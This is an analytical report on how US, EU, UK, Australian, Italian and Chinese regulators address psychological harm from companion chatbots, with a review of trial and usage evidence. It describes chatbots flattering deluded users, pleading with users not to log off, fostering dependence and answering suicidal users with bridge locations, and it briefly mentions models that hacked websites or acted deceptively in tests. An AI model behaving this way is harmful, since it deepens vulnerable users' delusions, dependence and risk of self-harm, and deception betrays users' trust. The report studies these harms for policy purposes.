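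The 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, relied less on deception. The FTC alleged that Epic had left voice and text chat on by default while matching children and teenagers with strangers. Some of the children encountered bullying, threats and talk of suicide. The agency called the settings unfair, and Epic agreed to switch chat off by default for young players. A companion app could receive a similar order about default session limits or notifications. However, a chatbot company's own product writes the messages, while the bullying in *Fortnite* came from strangers.

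### The inquiry into seven companies

In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to issue orders seeking information about companion chatbots from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025). DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion bots and children's mental health.

The agency asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for negative effects before and after launch. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

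The answers about engagement may matter most for an unfairness case. An internal test that showed longer sessions and worse sleep would be evidence of both the injury and the company's reason for accepting it. But the inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, so it may produce less evidence about harm to adults.

The orders were for a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, but Commissioner Mark Meador wrote in a separate statement that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer protection law. He wanted the FTC to act if the study found violations.

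As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings, which isn't unusual. It began studying investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024 and published a staff report in January 2025. An earlier study of social media and video streaming took almost four years. Most chatbot models change several times within a single year.

### Enforcement since then

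Before the inquiry began, the FTC had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, citing risks and harms to young users. The referral came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the FTC did not publish the complaint. Ferguson objected that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He became chairman days later, and the Justice Department does not appear to have filed the case.

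The FTC has kept suing companies that exaggerate what AI can do. In August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over their claims that an AI marketing service listened to people's conversations (FTC, 2026). It has apparently brought no case against the maker of a companion chatbot over psychological harm.

A much larger investigation is now under way. On September 30, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the agency had opened a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and requested documents about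 security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Unlike the 6(b) orders, these demands can lead directly to a case. But the incidents behind them mostly involve unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Questions about marketing and safeguards could produce evidence about suicide or dependence, although neither is the reported focus.

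On the day the FTC issued its document demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

### When a chatbot has a hidden aim

The FTC's most detailed recent statement about chatbots is a policy statement it proposed on July 1, 2026, on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect the best answer a model can give, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving them. The proposal quotes the companies' marketing as evidence of what they promised, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026).

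The agency was thinking mainly of politics. Ferguson asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and the FTC criticized a Colorado AI law that it believes pushes companies to alter their models' output. However, Inside Privacy (2026) summarized the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", which would include an undisclosed aim of keeping users in the conversation.

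A company might advertise an assistant that gives honest answers but train it to maximize the time people spend using it. When a user asks whether his neighbors are spying on him, the assistant says yes because agreement keeps people talking. Under the FTC's reasoning, the company has deceived him about the system's purpose, and the agency wouldn't have to prove that his paranoia grew worse.

The theory fits less well when the flattery is accidental. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors that result from the technology's limits, and sycophancy often emerges without anyone planning it. A company that measured the problem and kept the model unchanged because users came back more often would have a weaker excuse. A company could also escape the theory by disclosing that its chatbot flatters people to keep them online, but few would want to do that, and a line in the terms of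 service would not be enough.

Even a final policy statement would not have the force of a rule. BCLP (2026) pointed out that such statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC uses them to tell companies how it interprets Section 5, but a court can interpret the section differently.

### Acting late, and often without fines

The FTC cannot require a company to prove that a chatbot is safe before launch. It usually learns of a problem from complaints or the press, investigates for a year or more, and then negotiates or sues, so it may act only after a child has died.

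The FTC may act when a practice is *likely* to injure people, and it can ask a federal court to stop the practice while a case continues. Its orders commonly last 20 years and can require testing, outside audits and the deletion of data. In 2022 it made the former Weight Watchers delete algorithms built with data the company had improperly collected from children using a weight-loss app. Such an order would put a chatbot company under something like ongoing supervision, but only after the FTC had brought a case against it.

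The FTC's limited power to recover money for consumers is a bigger weakness. For decades the agency won refunds for cheated customers in court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved an award of about $1.3 billion against a payday lender, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this section permits injunctions but not refunds. The agency now has to seek refunds through slower or narrower routes.

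| What the company did | What the FTC can seek | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated Section 5 for the first time | An order to stop. Refunds require a further lawsuit, and the conduct must have been dishonest or fraudulent | A companion pressures users to stay |
| Violated an FTC order | Penalties of more than $50,000 per violation | A company repeats a health claim it had agreed to drop |
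| Violated an FTC rule | Penalties if it knew or should have known, and refunds | A company advertises with invented customers |
| Violated the online subscription law | Penalties and refunds | A companion subscription is very hard to cancel |
| Violated the children's privacy law | Penalties | A chatbot collects data from children under 13 without a parent's consent |

Payments can be large when a specific law applies. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had illegally collected information from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. Companies may also agree to pay in a settlement, as Cox Media Group did. An FTC lawyer would therefore look for a subscription or privacy violation, even in a case that was mainly about a child's despair. But the resulting order may require changes to the subscription page and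 not to the chatbot's conversations.

A rule about companion chatbot design would allow penalties for a first violation, but the FTC writes such rules slowly. It must show that the practice is prevalent, consult the public more than once, and offer a hearing where interested parties may question witnesses. Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, calculated in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (2015) that rules made this way had taken more than five years on average. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on canceling subscriptions because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

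Part of the reason is political history. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, and a Washington Post editorial mocked it as a "national nanny". Congress responded in 1980 by restricting the FTC's powers, including its power to ban children's advertising through a rule based on unfairness. That restriction might block a rule against promoting companion chatbots to children, but a rule about what the app does when a child tries to log off would be less likely to conflict with it.

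The FTC has no settlements over companion chatbots yet, so the usual argument that it can manage without a rule is less convincing for them. That argument depends on companies treating each other's settlements as warnings, which worked reasonably well for privacy promises.

### The free-speech defense

Chatbot companies argue that their products' output is speech and that the government may not punish them for it. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), Keith Fentonmiller made this argument against the FTC's accuracy proposal. He relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave violent video games full First Amendment protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which protected platforms' choices about what to show. He wrote that the Court regards what the agency calls steering as editing.

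Fentonmiller's example is Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic outlook while promising the truth. Under the proposal, it might face charges for giving the religious answers its users want. He also recalled that in 2004 the FTC declined to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", because acting would have meant judging the news itself.

These objections are strong against an agency that wants to decide which answers are accurate, but they don't apply to ordinary false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. The FTC doesn't have to judge any conversation to sue over an untested claim that a chatbot relieves depression. Fentonmiller approved of the DoNotPay case.

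The good-night plea is a harder case because it consists of words, and a company could compare it to a sad scene in a novel. If the character also asks for money in the same message, the plea looks like a sales pitch, which the government may regulate more freely. For a free app, the FTC would do better to challenge things that don't depend on the message, such as notifications at 2 a.m. or a missing age check. Judges may also demand proof of causation, since the Court in *Brown* dismissed studies that found only a correlation between violent games and aggression.

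Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech remains an open question. In *Garcia*, the judge wrote that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and the case settled before she had to decide. The Consumer Federation of America overstated the ruling when it told the FTC that *Garcia* had affirmed that chatbot output is not protected speech. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, and a companion chatbot that learns what keeps each person talking is similar to those feeds in some ways.

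Ferguson's position will be awkward in court. In January 2025 he dissented from the Snap complaint because he thought it violated the First Amendment, but by July 2026 he was proposing to police the hidden aims of every AI system. He could say that disclosure rules are less intrusive than a case about harmful replies, but a company's lawyer could still quote his dissent against the FTC.

### Section 230

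Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from being held liable as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The protection also applies in civil cases brought by the FTC.

For a general-purpose chatbot the defense looks weak, because no other person wrote the reply. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court denied protection to a website that sold private telephone records, because the site had paid researchers to obtain them and so had helped develop the unlawful content. A company whose model composes each sentence has contributed much more than that website did. The company might argue that the model only rearranges what other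 people wrote or what the user asked for. No appeals court has settled this question for chatbots.

Services that host user-made characters have a better argument. On Character.AI, the creator chooses the character's name, tagline, description and greeting. If a user writes "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" in the greeting, the company can plausibly say that the false claim is the user's. It can't plausibly say that about a license number the model makes up three messages later. In the testers' experiment, the creator had specified that the character was unlicensed, so the claim to be licensed could only have come from the company's system.

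Section 230 also gives a company little protection for its own statements, such as a promise to parents that its characters are safe for teenagers. The same applies to a decision to send notifications at night, which the FTC can challenge without treating the company as the publisher of anyone else's words.

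## Online-safety, AI and data-protection regulators outside the United States

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered the maker of a companion chatbot to suspend its service in Italy in February 2023, more than two and a half years before the FTC sent its questions to seven companies. The Garante did not have to classify the chatbot as a medical device or show that it had injured anyone. Privacy, online-content and AI regulators in other countries also have some authority over chatbots that make no medical claims. Not all of their laws mention psychological harm, but some describe it in more detail than any product safety law does.

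### Why Italy used privacy law against Replika

The chatbot was Replika, made by Luka, which advocacy groups later reported to the FTC. Users can set Replika up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reported that the Garante cited specific risks to children. The Garante therefore didn't have to decide whether Replika has a medical purpose, which device regulators could have argued about for years.

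The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A company that processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent. It must also explain clearly what it does with the data and design its service to protect that data. What a user tells a companion chatbot about his divorce is personal data, so the GDPR applies whether or not the app counts as a product.

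After a further decision in June 2023, the Garante concluded the case on April 10, 2025, with a €5 million fine and an order to comply. The EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board that coordinates Europe's privacy authorities, lists the GDPR articles that Luka broke. They fall into three groups:

- **Legal basis (Article 6).** Luka's privacy policy referred vaguely to contracts, consent and legal authorization without specifying which applied to which use of data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*.
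- **Information (Articles 12 and 13).** The policy did not tell users enough about what happened to their data.
- **Responsibility and design (Articles 24 and 25).** Luka said that minors could not use Replika, but until February 2, 2023, it had no way of checking anyone's age. The checks it added later still had several deficiencies, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*.

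The decision may not be final. The Garante's press release, *AI*, mentions a pending court challenge, and no outcome appears to be public. The Garante also opened a new investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

Privacy law worked partly because it was already in force. In February 2023, neither the EU's new product safety regulation nor its AI law applied yet. The GDPR also requires a company to be able to show that it complies, so Luka's failure to identify a legal basis was itself a violation, and the Garante did not have to prove that a conversation had caused anyone distress. Finally, a privacy authority can order a company to stop processing data. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the Garante's order had much the same effect as taking Replika off the market.

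However, a company can fix its data practices without changing how its chatbot treats people. Luka's GDPR violations did not include fostering dependence, so even if the company obtained valid consent, rewrote its privacy policy and checked ages properly, Replika could still plead with a 40-year-old to stay up until three in the morning.

### Australia's notices and codes

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online content, began by sending legal notices on October 16, 2025, to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The companies had to explain in detail how they had protected children between July and September 2025. The notices covered sexually explicit material and eSafety's concern that the chatbots might expose children to talk of suicide and self-harm.

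The commissioner can send such a notice without evidence of harm. A company that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. eSafety published a report on the answers in March 2026, while the FTC, which sent similar orders in September 2025, has not yet published one. eSafety found that the services were not equipped to respond to mental health crises, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

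Australia's binding Age-Restricted Material Codes, which took effect on March 9, 2026, cover AI companions, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The codes are meant to keep children away from material such as pornography and encouragement of self-harm. If a company breaks a code, the commissioner can direct it to comply, and ignoring that direction can cost the company up to A$49.5 million.

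According to eSafety, all four companies responded to the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai ended free access to its companions, and Nomi promised further age checks. The commissioner obtained these changes without announcing any fines, although the notices may not fully explain Character.AI's decision because it was also facing lawsuits in the United States.

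Nearly all of these measures protect children. Age checks do little for an adult who has stopped seeing friends because of a companion chatbot, and companies cannot filter out dependence the way they can filter out harmful material.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological harm". That definition removes the obstacle that Feldman sees at the CPSC. But the Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a user-to-user service, works as a search service or publishes pornographic content, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026).

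Under the Online Safety Act, a platform where users share the characters they create can qualify as a user-to-user service. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that a general-purpose chatbot that searches the web may qualify as a search service, because the legal definition includes any service that lets users search more than one website or database. A companion app that only talks to one person at a time, and generates its replies from its own model without searching the web, may be neither. The Act's protections for teenagers who read other users' posts about suicide may therefore not extend to teenagers who discuss suicide with such an app.

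In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, whose companion service Joi.com had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. Ofcom is examining whether Novi's age checks keep children away from pornography, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* reported that Ofcom also opened an investigation that month into X over its chatbot Grok. Neither investigation is about dependence or delusions.

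The UK government announced on February 16, 2026, that it would bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). These duties could cover the gravest accusation against chatbots, that they encourage suicide, which is a crime in the UK. But the crime requires intent, and a company would argue that nobody intended the reply. Flattering a deluded user is not a crime, so the duties would not cover it. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, technology lawyer Lauro Fava warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate legislation that is already too prescriptive.

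New Acts let ministers extend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, without another Act of Parliament, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Ministers do not appear to have used that power for chatbots yet. In late August, Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) still described the government's plans as intentions. One plan is to keep under-18s out of chatbot services that primarily offer sexualized content, which would leave most companion chatbots for adults unaffected.

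### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Two of the outright bans in the EU's AI Act could apply to chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It has the same condition about harm, but officials do not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

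Both bans apply regardless of a product's intended purpose and cover general-purpose chatbots, according to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. In one example, a company's wellness chatbot is meant to promote a healthy lifestyle but pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and have a heart attack, and took no precautions, the chatbot is illegal even though the company meant no harm.

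The ban on manipulation might also cover sycophancy. The Commission accepts that a model can learn manipulative techniques during training, and that the ban can apply even if no human intended this. But it would not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The ban also refers to a "decision", and a user whose paranoia deepens has not obviously made one. However, the Commission includes the formation of opinions and beliefs in the free choice that the ban protects.

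The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The guidelines include psychological harm, which they describe as adverse effects on mental health and on "psychological and emotional well-being". The Commission notes that such harm may accumulate slowly and is difficult to measure. It advises officials to consider:

- how severe the harm is
- its context and cumulative effects
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
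- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

Under these criteria, encouraging someone to harm themselves is significant harm, while temporary discomfort usually is not. Dependence is harder to classify. The Commission's examples prohibit a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially leads to suicidal behavior, but allow a humanlike companion that keeps users engaged and is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. An adult who depends on a companion but still goes to work falls between these examples. The answer is clearer for children, because the guidelines list dependency on the service as a psychological harm in itself.

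The Commission does not consider loneliness a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting an adult's loneliness can therefore violate only the ban on manipulation, and that violation is harder to prove. A person with a long-term mental impairment may count as disabled, in which case both bans would protect them.

Officials must show a plausible causal link between the technique, the person's changed behavior and the harm, although they can act before the harm occurs. They also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. A company is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events the company could not have known about. Companies will probably use this defense in most suicide cases, because other troubles often contribute.

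The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission also advises officials to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A separate duty requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI. This may help someone who mistakes a "therapist" character for a human professional, but it does little to prevent attachment to the chatbot.

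### Who enforces the AI Act, and when

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, and anyone can complain to them. But according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That law entered into force on July 27, 2026. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually supervise a small companion app that runs on another company's model.

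The Omnibus also changed the timetable:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2026) |
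| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2027) |

The delays could affect therapy chatbots and AI toys. They matter less for a companion app without a medical purpose, because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main protections for users of such an app are the bans and the disclosure duty, which already apply.

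No authority appears to have used the EU AI Act's bans over psychological harm from a chatbot. The Act's first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### China's rules on emotional companions

Of the five jurisdictions, only China has adopted rules specifically for companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They apply to AI services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

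This definition depends on what the service does, so a company cannot avoid it by disclaiming a medical purpose. Work assistants and question-answering tools are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them later might lose the exemption, though its maker could argue that it does not imitate a person. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

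City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text. Article 8 prohibits content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, and verbal abuse that damages users' mental health. It also prohibits pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Read literally, the last prohibition requires damage to relationships as well as dependence, so it might not protect someone who already had no close relationships. Article 10 is broader because it prohibits companies from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

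Several duties are specific enough for an inspector to check:

- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user of the time.
- If a user shows signs of dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that AI is generating the replies.
- When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them back.
- Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companions to children under 14.

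China's duty to let users leave would prohibit a companion chatbot that keeps the conversation going when a user tries to say good night. A Chinese official would have to prove only that the feature obstructed the user's exit, not that it was likely to cause injury, as the FTC would.

If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt suicide or is otherwise in mortal danger, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft rules also required companies to pass such conversations to human operators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final text requires "necessary measures" without mentioning operators. The duty to alert a contact might save lives, but it also requires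 companies to monitor intimate conversations, and a false alarm could reveal a secret to a relative the user was hiding it from.

A company must assess its service's safety and send a report to provincial officials when it launches the service, adds companion features or significantly changes the service. It must do so again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the company recognizes and handles crises. Officials review the reports every year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that the company has completed the assessment for its app. The company therefore bears part of the burden of showing that its service is safe, but the rules do not require the clinical trials that the FDA expects of a therapy chatbot.

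The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. An order to stop offering the service would cost a large company far more. No penalty under the rules appears to be public yet.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticized the rules for defining vulnerable groups too crudely. The rules give special protections to minors and older people, and the scholars proposed also considering users' mental state. That would fit the evidence behind the American lawsuits better, since a 35-year-old with psychosis may be in more danger than a healthy 70-year-old. But the company would then have to collect even more sensitive data to find out who was ill.

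Other governments could not simply copy Article 8, because it also prohibits content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism". The same officials therefore police both emotional dependence and political speech. A democracy could adopt the duties on reminders, exits and crises separately, since they do not depend on those provisions.

### Naming psychological harm and acting on it

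| Law | Psychological harm | What officials must show | Action over chatbots by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in Italy | Not mentioned as a separate ground for the Replika fine | Unlawful use of data or missing safeguards | Suspension and a €5 million fine, which Luka challenged |
| Australia's Online Safety Act and codes | Mainly children's exposure to content about suicide and self-harm | Failure to answer a notice or follow a direction | Notices to four companies, which changed their services |
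| UK Online Safety Act | Included in the definition of harm | A covered service that breaks a duty | Investigations of X and Novi, not about dependence |
| EU AI Act | Named in the preamble and guidelines | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | No known case over psychological harm |
| China's Interim Measures | Named in the rules, including dependence | A breach of a specific duty or ban | No known penalty |

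The regulators that have achieved most so far did not have to prove psychological harm. The Garante relied on data practices, and eSafety obtained changes by demanding answers about child protection. China and the EU have laws that address the harm more directly, but China's is less than five months old, and the EU's bans require officials to prove much more than a missing age check. The laws that mention adults' dependence on companion chatbots are still untested, and enforcement has mostly concerned children and data.

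## How far the evidence of harm would satisfy a regulator

To act on psychological harm itself, rather than on data practices or missing age checks, a US agency would need to know whether chatbots cause such harm, how often, and how severe it is. No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Randomized trials are the best way to show cause, but they usually miss rare cases of severe harm. Lawsuits describe such cases in detail but can't be used to estimate how rare they are.

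### Trials lasting weeks

The best-known trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to have conversations on personal, impersonal or open topics. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain both changes.

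Participants who talked longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT. But the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use, and someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article that favors suing AI companies, described heavy users as worse off than non-users, although the trial had no non-users.

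Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most of the users they sampled treated ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide serious harm to a few.

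A larger trial tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal signals of an open language model to make five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, simulated emotion and confided in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions were more engaging at first, but most of that advantage wore off. Users of the warm versions still felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, than users of the cold versions. The warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

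Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependence is forming. They calculated a number needed to harm, meaning how many people must use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show this pattern:

NNH = 1 / (P(pattern with warm version) − P(pattern with cold version))

The answer was 23, which implies a difference of about 4 percentage points. For warm conversations about emotional topics, it was 11. Because people were randomly assigned to versions, this is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment. But the pattern is not a diagnosis, and the people who showed it did not necessarily suffer.

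Other studies found a benefit or no effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial in which people who used a companion chatbot every day did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health from people who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a study in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Nobody can check what those users would have done without Replika, and the same uncertainty affects claims that a chatbot caused a death.

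*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reported that users of the wellness chatbot Ash became more satisfied with their relationships, but controlled trials have not yet confirmed this.

All these trials were too small to detect rare but severe harm. If none of the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial had a psychotic episode, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 327, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of participants. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would be far too small for any of these trials to detect, but it would affect 8,000 people among 800 million users.

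### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to do much damage. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But intensive use at the follow-up was indirectly linked to lower well-being, because people who used chatbots intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

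Multiplying those two associations gives the size of the link:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. Few people would notice a difference that small. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the same follow-up survey measured use, time with others and final well-being. People who were already isolated may have turned to Character.AI for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, so the study cannot show how they fared.

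*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) was less reassuring. Yuan and colleagues analyzed social media posts and found increases in several kinds of distressed expression among users of AI companions. In interviews, users also described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. The analysis of posts was a quasi-experiment, which is weaker evidence of cause than a trial because people are not assigned to groups at random.

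### From a weekly rate to a number of people

OpenAI has published its own estimates of how often people in trouble use ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to Platformer, which gives:

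800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

About 1.2 million people a week had conversations that OpenAI would classify as showing suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 had conversations it would classify as showing psychosis or mania.

Neither figure counts the people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the 1.2 million were not planning suicide, because OpenAI accepts false alarms to catch more real cases. If 1,000 of every million users were planning suicide, and the system caught 900 of them but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, it would raise 999 false alarms, more than half of all its flags. The system also misses people who never mention their plans. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many people would be counted more than once.

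More importantly, OpenAI's published rate measures what users write, not how ChatGPT's replies affect them. Millions of Americans seriously considered suicide every year before ChatGPT existed. The rate is compatible with the replies harming 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million users, or 1,200 people a week, and also with the replies helping that many.

A regulator could still use the rates to show exposure, since they suggest that a great many people in danger talk to ChatGPT and that OpenAI knows this.

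### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies by sending it scripted messages. Advocate Magazine described a test by Moore and colleagues in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and ChatGPT listed some. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reported on an evaluation of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities.

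Shen and colleagues sent messages with psychotic content to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the results came out, so an agency that relied on the study would be using evidence about a product that had already changed.

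OpenAI's own tests show how much a company can improve its chatbot's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. On conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms, the score rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which would make it hard for a regulator to set a pass mark.

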